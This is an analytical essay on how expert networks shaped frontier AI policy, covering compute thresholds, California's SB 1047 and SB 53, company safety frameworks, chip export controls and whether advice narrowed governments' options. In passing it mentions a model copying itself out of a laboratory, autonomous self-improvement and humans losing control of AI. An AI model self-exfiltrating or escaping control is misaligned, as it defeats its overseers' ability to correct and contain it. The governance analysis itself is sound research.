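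Biden signed Executive Order 14110 six weeks later, with a trigger of 10²⁶. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican critic of the order, linked it directly to Alstott's testimony. In a letter to Matheny on behalf of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he wrote that the order captured all six of the testimony's recommendations.

The order covered many of the same issues, but its demands were weaker. Alstott wanted developers to protect their models from theft, while the order required them to report what protection they had. He wanted each frontier model to be independently assessed and possibly held back if it was unsafe. The order required companies to report the results of their own safety tests but, as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), did not oblige them to run any.

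Alstott also wanted the government to know about computing clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the order's threshold as 10²⁰ operations per second combined with very fast networking. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip at the time, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, so the order's threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's figure.

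There is still good evidence that RAND influenced the text. Cruz's letter cites a Politico report that Alstott and his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on the section containing the reporting duty. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Although Cruz was trying to discredit the order and RAND to calm a controversy, they disagree only about how much RAND contributed.

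The matching numbers are weaker evidence than they look. In 2023 the largest models had been trained with a few times 10²⁵ operations, so anyone who wanted a power-of-ten threshold that covered the next generation of models but no existing ones would have arrived at 10²⁶ independently. The order also set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds in general, were unsure that this one made sense.

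Biden would probably have imposed some kind of reporting duty even without RAND. He could not create a licensing system by himself, but the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, let him demand information from companies. Leading developers had also promised the White House in July that they would test their models and share information about risks. Without the compute specialists, the order might well have named companies or left the Commerce Department to define what triggered the duty, because few other people had a workable trigger ready.

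#### The European line

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated uses of AI and had no rules for foundation models. By late 2023 the EU's institutions agreed that these models needed some attention, but disagreed about how to regulate them. According to a note from the Council of the EU (2023), which represents national governments, the European Parliament wanted the law itself to include duties for the models. The Council had planned to set the rules for general-purpose systems later, in implementing acts.

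Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, set out the positions in the last days of the talks. Spain, which chaired the Council, wanted two tiers, with stricter duties for the upper one. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation". The French developer Mistral complained about the burden of compliance. In a paper it circulated in October, Google (2023) said that thresholds based on computing power, training data or user numbers were unsuitable, and asked for a code of practice for the most advanced models.

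The supporters of self-regulation lost, even though the EU's three largest economies backed them. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report that negotiators had agreed to classify any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, wrote that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

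European negotiators did not get the idea of compute criteria from Biden's order, signed on October 30, because Google was already arguing against such criteria earlier that month. It is much less clear who did give them the idea. They probably would have set a numerical threshold anyway. Their Digital Services Act already used one for online platforms, at 45 million monthly users, and the AI Act lists user numbers among the other grounds for putting a model in the upper tier. The specialists probably contributed the unit of measurement, while the politicians chose a level low enough to cover models already on sale.

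#### Why officials found the measure usable

A developer can tell officials roughly how much computing it has paid for, but not whether its next model will be dangerous, because it doesn't know. Heim and Koessler explain that training compute is a single number that a company can calculate before training begins and a cloud provider can check without seeing the model's design. A company can't easily reduce that number to avoid regulation without making its model worse.

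Training with more compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, so most universities and small firms could tell at once that the rules did not apply to them. They compare the threshold to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of first checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and studying the risk in detail only if it does. They argue for using compute to select which models to examine more closely, and tests of those models to determine what safeguards they need.

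Agencies could administer compute thresholds but had no workable way to test directly for danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the American order showed that agencies can run a compute-based reporting system. It adds that nobody tested whether the system would catch a developer determined to lie, and that every existing system relies on figures that companies supply themselves.

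#### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others. A year later she published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which became the standard criticism of compute thresholds. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. Smaller models regularly overtake larger ones because developers find better data and training methods, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

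Heim and Koessler accept much of this. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk, but each connection is loose. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else linked compute to risk, compute and risk would have a correlation of only about 0.5.

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, illustrates the problem. It uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Yet its developers reported that it beat leading American models on several benchmarks and cost under $6 million to train.

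The law also leaves out a growing share of computing. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the American and European thresholds counted only the computing used to train a model, not the computing it uses to answer questions. Developers now get much better results by letting a model work on a problem for longer, which adds nothing to its training total.

A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models as well as too few. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, a $70 million training run costs $35 million two years later, so some of the developers who cross the threshold will be fairly small.

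#### Revenue tests

American states kept the threshold and dealt with small developers by adding a test of money.

| Instrument | Compute trigger | Money test | Main duties | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | None | Report training runs, security measures and test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | None | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force |
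| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown capability, audits, liability | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | $500 million in annual revenue | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

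A revenue test protects start-ups and universities, but it measures a developer's ability to pay for compliance rather than the danger of its model. A new company with rich investors and almost no sales could train one of the world's most capable models and avoid the full duties. The test also leaves Hooker's objection unresolved, because a developer that stays under 10²⁶ operations through clever engineering is exempt however much it earns.

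Without this network, the American order probably would not have regulated frontier models by compute in 2023. The idea has since gained other supporters, including a group of influential Chinese scholars whom *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) mentions. By the time California and New York wrote their laws, earlier American texts had already used 10²⁶ as the threshold.

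### Licensing and SB 1047

Licensing would have required developers to get the government's permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Its prominent backers in 2023 included Altman, the RAND researcher who had lobbied congressional staff, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who put it in a bipartisan framework that September. Alstott proposed a similar system of independent assessments, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. Congress never passed any of these proposals.

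The specialists themselves had doubts about licensing. Anderljung and colleagues considered it but warned that it could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and that regulators who depended on industry for expertise might come to favour the industry. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom they thanked for his comments, published a long criticism that July, arguing that restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies would create a dangerous imbalance of power and harm open development.

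Licensing was also legally harder to enact than reporting because it needed an act of Congress, which has passed very few laws on AI. The reporting duty needed only a president's signature. In the same months, the same network secured the reporting duty but not licensing, the stronger measure. Its support seems to have mattered most where officials could act with little effort and under powers they already had.

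California's Senate Bill 1047 was the most serious attempt to go further by statute. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, was one of its sponsors. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year, but not to obtain a licence. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe.

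Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern machine learning, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected, in an argument close to Hooker's, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

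Newsom then asked Li and two others to lead a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Deborah Raji, who had worried that a focus on extinction would crowd out present harms, co-wrote it. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which followed much of the report's advice.

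The new law also used 10²⁶ as its trigger, and Newsom signed it, which suggests that his main objection to SB 1047 was not that size is a bad guide to danger. He probably rejected SB 1047 because of its shutdown requirement, audits and special liability for catastrophes, which the new law left out. The change of experts may have helped him explain the change of policy. But he chose the second group after he had decided against SB 1047, and he picked a critic of that bill to help lead the group, so its report can't be treated as an independent cause.

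### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework starts as a set of promises a company makes to itself. The company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and says what protections it will need before it trains or releases a model with any of them. It then tests its models as they improve. In the original version, a company would stop if its protections were not ready.

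METR, the evaluation non-profit, set out the general scheme in September 2023, and Anthropic published the first full policy the same month. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) traces what followed. OpenAI published its version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. In May 2024, about eight months after Anthropic's policy, 16 companies at an international summit in Seoul promised to write their own frameworks and publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Seventeen Chinese developers later made similar voluntary commitments.

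The European Union then made company safety policies part of the system for complying with the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks but says little about how. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and a company that follows it can more easily show that it obeys the law. Pistillo, who works at the safety non-profit Apollo Research, noted that the code's second draft required signatories to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" with the core elements of the companies' own policies. The final code of July 2025 kept this requirement.

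The Commission appointed Anderljung as a vice-chair of the group that drafted the code's rules on companies' internal risk management. The other vice-chair was Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who also co-wrote the California report. These appointments are stronger evidence of influence than a shared idea or funder, because the vice-chairs had an official part in writing the text. But they still had to take it through several public drafts, on which companies, governments and civil society groups commented.

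#### What changed when the promise became a duty

Before California's SB 53 took effect, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. Now, if a company skips a six-monthly test for dangerous abilities that it committed to in its framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The law also covers large developers that had not voluntarily adopted a framework.

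But the company still writes most of the framework. It can switch to testing once a year if it publishes the revised version within 30 days and gives its reasons. California requires companies to explain how they handle catastrophic risk but doesn't define how much risk is too much. The EU code goes further, because its signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, although they set many of the criteria themselves.

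In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause if it had no significant lead over competitors. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had already pointed out a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without them, and called it a relaxation of commitments. Legislators in California had copied the form of Anthropic's policy, but their law does not stop the company from withdrawing the policy's most demanding promise, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

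Specialists had pointed out other weaknesses before the states acted. Pistillo groups them as complaints that the frameworks were too vague, too narrow and too hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI's framework, for instance, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and two honest testers could disagree about whether a model gave it. Illinois has tried to address the last complaint by requiring audits from 2028. An auditor can establish whether a company did what its framework promised, which is a separate question from whether the promises were good enough.

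Other designs received less attention. Some researchers wanted numerical limits on risk, and Pistillo wanted standards bodies to define the warning signs of each dangerous ability so that all companies would measure the same thing. Mengesha complained that the frameworks dealt almost entirely with prevention. He proposed a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would record what they would do in a given emergency, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory. Regulators could then find gaps and contradictions in these plans before anything went wrong.

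Governments would probably have asked AI companies for written safety plans even without METR, Anthropic and the researchers around them. Many countries already require similar plans from food producers and offshore oil operators, and regulators who know less than the companies they regulate often choose this method. The AI companies also had reason to prefer rules that resembled what they were already doing. But without METR, Anthropic and those researchers, it is much less likely that the plans would have centred on tests for dangerous abilities.

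### Chip export controls

The export controls have the longest history and the most powerful supporters outside the network. Matheny founded CSET at Georgetown in 2019, after running a research agency for American intelligence. In 2020 its researchers Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that the United States and its allies should restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips, so that China would keep depending on democracies for the chips. The same year Ben Buchanan, also at CSET, described AI as the product of data, algorithms and computing power, and discussed export controls as a way to influence the last of these.

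Several of these people then went into government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used official records to show that Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, hired Buchanan to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university monthly. Khan also moved to the National Security Council. According to the newspaper, Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding.

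On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment. Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular companies, but the new ones applied to a whole country and used technical limits on a chip's computing performance and on how fast it could exchange data with other chips.

Nvidia soon found a weakness in the design. It sold Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip with the same computing performance but a slower connection, which put the chip just under the second limit. A year later the department dropped the connection test and tightened the rules on performance. A limit on hardware is evidently easier to design around than a limit on training, judging by *Training Compute Thresholds*, because a manufacturer can reduce the one feature the rule measures and leave the rest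 unchanged.

#### RAND's claim

Matheny left the White House before the first rule appeared and became head of RAND in July 2022, according to the U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". The executive action was Biden's order on AI. The date suggests that the export controls were that month's revised rules, not the original ones.

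The head of an organisation made this claim to his own staff, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying the wording to supplying a paper that somebody read. Reporting about RAND's drafts independently supports the claim about the AI order. The public evidence is thinner for the export controls. The government records show who hired Buchanan and who paid him, but not what he wrote. The news outlet Semafor called him one of the "key architects" of the chip restrictions. He told the Washington Examiner that he followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

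According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023), Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion, partly on research for policymakers about technology and security. That gift came too late to have paid for the analyses he was describing, but an earlier one, in April, could have. We can't tell from either gift whether the Commerce Department would have written a different rule without RAND.

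#### Would the controls have come anyway?

The United States would almost certainly have restricted chip exports to China in some form without the expert papers. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and in 2020 it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Both parties wanted to slow China's military development, and officials had reasons for doing so that were unrelated to effective altruism or catastrophic AI risk.

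CSET's researchers more plausibly affected the target and the timing. Someone who thought of computing power as the main input to AI would write a rule about the chips that train large models, whoever bought them, while someone worried mainly about Huawei's telephone networks would write a rule about Huawei. Thinking about computing power also made it possible to write the rule in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and most politicians began to think about such models. The written record fits this account well, since the CSET papers came first and some of the people who wrote them later had access to the decision. But defence officials who had never read the papers could have reached the same view, and only internal drafts would show whether they did.

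The main alternative was to keep selling chips to China. American chipmakers argued that these sales paid for their research and kept Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That argument lost in 2022 but has since regained much of its influence. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, which extended licensing requirements to most of the world and covered the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump's administration withdrew the rule that May but left the 2022 controls on China in place. Trump loosened those controls in stages. He allowed Nvidia to resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in the summer of 2025, and in December announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

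Supporters of tighter controls lost in Congress too. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text after Nvidia campaigned against it. Anthropic had urged the new administration to keep strict controls, and the researchers who first argued for them were by then well known in Washington, but neither had as much influence as Nvidia and a president who wanted the sales.

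## Do these networks narrow what governments consider?

Suppose a government asks eight specialists how to reduce the risks of frontier AI, and all eight recommend testing the models. Officials set up a testing programme and never discuss whether the state should own the developers. The advice may have narrowed their options, but perhaps nobody had worked out how public ownership would function, or the finance ministry would have refused to pay for it regardless of the advice.

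To show that advisers narrowed the options governments considered, a researcher needs to identify a workable option with informed supporters, then show that officials never examined it and that the advice they received was the reason. Options that officials examined and rejected don't count, which rules out SB 1047, because Governor Newsom knew what the bill contained when he vetoed it. The best evidence would be an agenda, briefing paper or early draft that shows who left the option out, as the record of the Asilomar meeting does. No evidence this clear has come to light for frontier AI, partly because so much of the advice is private.

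Comparing lists of policies is a weaker method, but the material is public. Specialists have proposed many policies, researchers have surveyed experts about some of them, and pollsters have asked the public about a few. If specialists have proposed an option and the public likes it, but expert surveys never include it, the omission is worth investigating.

### What specialists have proposed

The literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, which Matthijs Maas compiled in late 2023, has almost 800 notes. Besides pauses and licences, it lists changes to liability, insurance, competition and copyright law, public trusts that would control training data, a treaty to cap computing power, and a joint international project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development. It also covers what people outside government can do, from strikes to shareholder votes against a chief executive. The supply of ideas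 is therefore wide, with more options than a government department could study in a year.

There are fewer finished designs. Maas notes that researchers had done more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. He also says he had found little work on the items he lists without a source. His general list of government powers cites research on liability and competition law but none on nationalising firms. He doesn't include employment law among the laws he suggests legislatures could amend, although he mentions unions as a way for employees to put pressure on AI companies.

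Maas deliberately didn't rank the proposals, so an official who has time to consider only five has to ask someone which five. Her choice of adviser may matter more than the length of the list.

### What surveyed experts endorse

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). These labs were the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and two of them, Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim, also wrote influential papers on compute thresholds.

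Of the 92 people invited to the survey, 51 answered. On average, 85.2% agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Support reached 98% for risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside audits. Even the least popular idea, that labs should notify one another before deploying powerful models, scored slightly above neutral.

Every statement concerned the labs' own conduct, so respondents had no chance to say whether a government should tax the labs, break them up or stop them. Schuett and colleagues had drawn the statements from labs' existing and planned practices, published proposals and conversations with colleagues. A list compiled this way will contain many measures the industry can accept.

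Respondents supported measures less strongly when they involved government. On a scale from −2 to 2, risk assessments before release averaged 1.9, compared with 1.1 for registering large training runs with a government body and 0.9 for notifying one before deployment. Lab staff rated notification 0.5 and academics rated it 1.5, but with so few respondents the difference was not statistically significant.

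*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found much less agreement. In August and September 2025, the researchers interviewed 25 people about AI systems that could do AI research, including 11 current or former employees of frontier companies and nine academics. Twenty thought automating AI research was one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers then asked about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if a model crosses them.

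Participants were split on red lines, and even supporters saw problems with them. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger. A vaguer one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", describes the danger better, but nobody can say exactly when a model has reached it. One lab researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another participant worried that governments would set limits so early that they blocked useful work, or too late to matter.

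According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures. The results section identifies only five who clearly preferred them to fixed limits, often saying so without being asked. Both statements can be true if most participants liked transparency measures but didn't see them as a substitute for fixed limits. The interviews therefore don't show that AI researchers as a group would choose transparency measures over fixed limits.

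#### How the choice of respondents can create a consensus

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI policy and half of them want licensing. The organisers of a survey send it to the 80 people they know in the field, 60 of whom want licensing. If 60% of the supporters reply but only 40% of the opponents do, the survey will have 36 supporters and 8 opponents. The organisers will report 82% support, even though every answer was honest and they did nothing unusual.

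Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their invitation list probably favoured people they knew. About half of their respondents (25) worked at AGI labs, compared with 13 in academia and 13 in civil society. The lab staff agreed with the survey's statements more than the others did. The researchers suggest that later surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

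They also suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. Two people can both support an audit when one imagines two days of interviews and the other imagines six months inside the company. Respondents seemed to agree on nearly everything on the list but had very different ideas about what else was needed. When they could name missing practices, they suggested 50, and only two of these came from more than one person.

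Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 took part, and found ten of those 25 through professional contacts and referrals. But they also asked participants to recommend people who would disagree with them, which probably helps explain why their results were less uniform.

Forecasts of AGI can depend heavily on which experts are asked. In February 2026, a survey asked 59 people at a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk when there would be an even chance of AGI. The middle half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036. When 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a roughly similar question in 2023, the middle half ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The definitions differed and AI had advanced a lot between the surveys, but the choice of respondents probably explains much of the gap.

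One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent believers in those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos got attention, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos. Even within this group, estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%.

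### What the public and other specialists want

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI progress in return for safety. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In a Future of Life Institute poll published that October, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites earlier support of about 60% for the institute's call for a six-month pause.

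These polls measure sympathy more than demand for a particular law. Respondents didn't have to decide who would inspect the data centres, or what should happen if China carried on. The institute was also polling on a policy it campaigns for, and few people will object to waiting for proof of safety when the question mentions no drawbacks.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) makes a rare direct comparison of the public and AI researchers, though on the unusual question of whether developers should never build AI that has its own experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2, the public averaged 0.20 and AI researchers averaged −0.70. The researchers were even more opposed to a government ban (−0.91), although they wanted developers to put safeguards in place now (0.79). The public was deeply divided, so its average does not amount to a popular mandate. But officials who consulted only AI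 researchers on this question would hear much less support for prohibition than exists outside the field.

Specialists in other fields start from different problems. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) called for stronger employment laws, wider participation in decisions about AI, and strict limits on particular uses, such as the EU's ban on some kinds of facial recognition. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for a "public option", an AI model built and run by a public body. A small version already exists. In September 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, a language model they had trained on a publicly owned supercomputer.

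Supporters of a moratorium have also tried to answer the objection that no country would agree to one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that stopping serves a country's own interests if losing control of AI would do enough harm. As an invented example, suppose two countries are racing, and each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100 but a one-in-ten chance of a disaster. If the disaster would do a country 300 worth of harm, racing is worth 20 to it on average (50 − 30), so it races. If the harm would be 700, racing is worth −20 (50 − 70), and both countries would be better off stopping.

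Each country would still be tempted to cheat, because one that carried on alone would be sure of the prize, and racing would be worth 30 to it (100 − 70). It would prefer to stop regardless of what its rival did only if the loss from the disaster exceeded 1,000. Below that level, a moratorium depends on inspections, which Gasser and Brookings thought nobody could carry out.

### Comparing the lists

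| Option | Specialists' proposals in *Advanced AI Governance* | Surveyed experts | The public and other specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and audits | Many versions | 98% support for several kinds (Schuett and colleagues) | Most Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI down |
| Reports to government | Registration and reporting by frontier developers | Milder support in 2023; five of 25 interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits (Field and colleagues) | No question in these polls |
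| A halt to training | Temporary pauses, permanent moratoria, a treaty to cap compute | Strong support for a lab pausing its own work if it finds dangerous capabilities; a split over red lines | About 60% for a six-month pause; 64% against building superhuman AI before it is proven safe |
| Liability | Changes to liability, contract and insurance law | No question | The 2023 pause letter asked for it |
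| Competition | Merger control, action against abuse of dominance | No question | Many critics of large technology companies want it |
| Protection for workers | Unions and strikes, but no employment law | No question | Wang wants stronger employment laws |
| Public ownership | Data trusts and research hubs; no source for nationalising firms in the general list | No question | Schneier and Sanders want a public option |

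The middle column has gaps because the surveys included no questions about liability, competition law or public ownership. The gaps don't show that experts oppose these policies. An official who used such a survey to set priorities, as Schuett and colleagues suggested regulators could, might mistake the missing questions for a lack of support.

Most of these options reached officials, though often in other departments. California's legislature put liability into SB 1047, and the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and dropped it in 2025. Britain's competition authority published a review of foundation models in September 2023, and the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into big technology companies' investments in AI developers in January 2024. Biden's order told the Labor Department to write principles for employers who use AI. None of these options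 meets the test for narrowing, because officials examined them. There may be a milder problem, since a unit set up to study frontier AI can easily treat monopoly and employment as another department's job.

Nationalising a developer fails the test for a different reason. It has had few detailed designs, so officials had little to examine.

A halt to training comes closest to passing. It has eminent supporters and, according to polls, a sympathetic public, and some researchers have worked on how to verify one. When a reporter raised the pause letter in 2023, the White House pointed to work it was already doing. But the verification methods were unfinished, the companies were opposed, and most politicians wanted to stay ahead of China. Any of these could have kept a halt off the agenda without any influence from expert advisers.

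### The case that advice narrows the options

#### Crowding out

Many people in the AI ethics community think talk of extinction takes attention and money away from harms that are already happening. Wang makes this argument by comparing uses of the word "safety". The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used it to cover discrimination and biased systems, while SB 1047 used it mainly for mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could be safe in one sense but not the other. Wang argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down a wider debate.

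Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) show that the language of catastrophe reached the top of government. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. The warning came from a statement for which the Center for AI Safety had gathered signatures that May.

Their main evidence is a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, few of which dealt with infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They found the papers by searching for phrases such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so the search was unlikely to turn up work that was mainly about monopolies or jobs. The review is a fair criticism of what scholars of existential risk overlook, but it doesn't measure what officials neglected.

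One of their political examples is also weak. They write that JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Yet as vice-president, Vance told the 2025 Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety (quoted in Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*).

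Crowding out can happen only if attention is limited, so that more concern about one danger means less about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments on about 10,800 members of the public, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Wang's own account of Biden's order is also evidence against crowding out, since he notes that the order's idea of safety covered civil rights and disrupted jobs as well as biosecurity.

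Legislators can't take on several problems as easily as readers can, because passing two bills is harder than worrying about two problems. To settle whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces legislative work on present harms, researchers would have to count the hearings, staff and draft bills devoted to present harms before and after 2023, then compare them with the same counts for a subject that the focus on catastrophic risk didn't affect. Neither Wang nor Bareis and colleagues attempted this.

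#### Self-censorship

Advisers may leave out policies they favor because they expect them to fail. Suppose an adviser thinks that licensing would do ten units of good but has a 5% chance of passing, while a reporting duty would do one unit of good and has a 60% chance. The expected good is 0.5 units for licensing and 0.6 for the reporting duty, so she recommends the reporting duty. If ten advisers make the same calculation, the minister gets ten recommendations for a reporting duty and none for licensing. The minister may reasonably conclude that no serious person wants licensing, which further reduces its chance of passing.

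It is hard to tell from outside whether these networks narrow what governments consider. In *Radical Optionality*, for example, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend lavishly on the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate later. One of their arguments is that this is "more politically realistic" than a treaty against frontier development or a moratorium on building data centres, which they say have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They may have limited their proposals to what seemed politically feasible, but they also say they think the treaty and the moratorium are bad ideas, so they might have rejected both anyway.

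The French advocate who tells ministers' staff which measures they can support without political risk is a better example, though he is only one person. A proper test would compare what advisers recommend in public with what they would choose in an anonymous survey that included the drastic options. The February 2026 survey came close to this, but it had no separate category for a pause. One respondent wrote that it should have had one, and that they would have given a pause "much more" support.

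People also censor themselves in the other direction. Field and colleagues heard that academics who talked about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs ever better AI, risked ridicule from their peers, and one participant thought they might lose funding. Frontier companies encouraged the same conversations. A government that wants frank advice about extreme risks might therefore get less of it from universities than from the companies it is trying to regulate.

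#### Measures that fit existing rules

Busy officials like modular measures, which an agency can add to existing rules without redesigning anything else. A duty to publish test results is one example, but a public takeover of the largest developers would affect budgets, competition policy, defence contracts and trade.

Schuett and colleagues describe a simple path by which such measures become law. Companies experiment with them, the best ones become common practice, standards bodies write them down, and legislators then turn the standards into law. They add that in practice the steps often overlap. The path works well for audits and incident reports, but it excludes any measure that no company would try voluntarily, such as breaking itself up. If experts and officials wait for companies to show that a policy works, they will leave out most of the policies that would seriously reduce the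 companies' power.

Winter and Bullock would reply that modest measures keep stronger ones available. A government that already collects reports and employs people who understand them can write a licensing law in a crisis much faster than one starting from nothing. This is a good reason to begin by collecting information, provided that officials go on to design the stronger measures. The argument is weaker for people who want public ownership or new rights for workers, because a report on a model's ability to help with cyberattacks won't help anyone draft an employment law.

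### The case against

In early 2023 few governments had any policy on catastrophic risk from AI. Specialists gave them a reason to develop one, as well as thresholds, tests and safety plans to use in it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* traces the change from expert warnings in 2023 to new government institutions by 2025, and takes it as a sign that states now see losing control of AI as more harmful. Von der Leyen's speech, which Bareis and colleagues treat as a symptom of distorted priorities, is equally good evidence that experts put a neglected danger on the agenda.

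The same advice could have added a new kind of danger to governments' concerns while steering them towards a fairly small group of remedies. Evidence that officials became aware of catastrophic risk therefore doesn't rebut the complaint that they considered only tests and reports as remedies.

Disagreement among experts is a better answer. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about red lines and about whether the path to automated AI research was clear or full of obstacles. Sara Hooker helped write the paper that suggested a compute threshold, then became the best-known critic of such thresholds. Hinton and Li gave California opposite advice on SB 1047. A minister who hears such disagreements learns that there is more than one option, although experts can argue over where to set a threshold without anyone questioning whether to have one.

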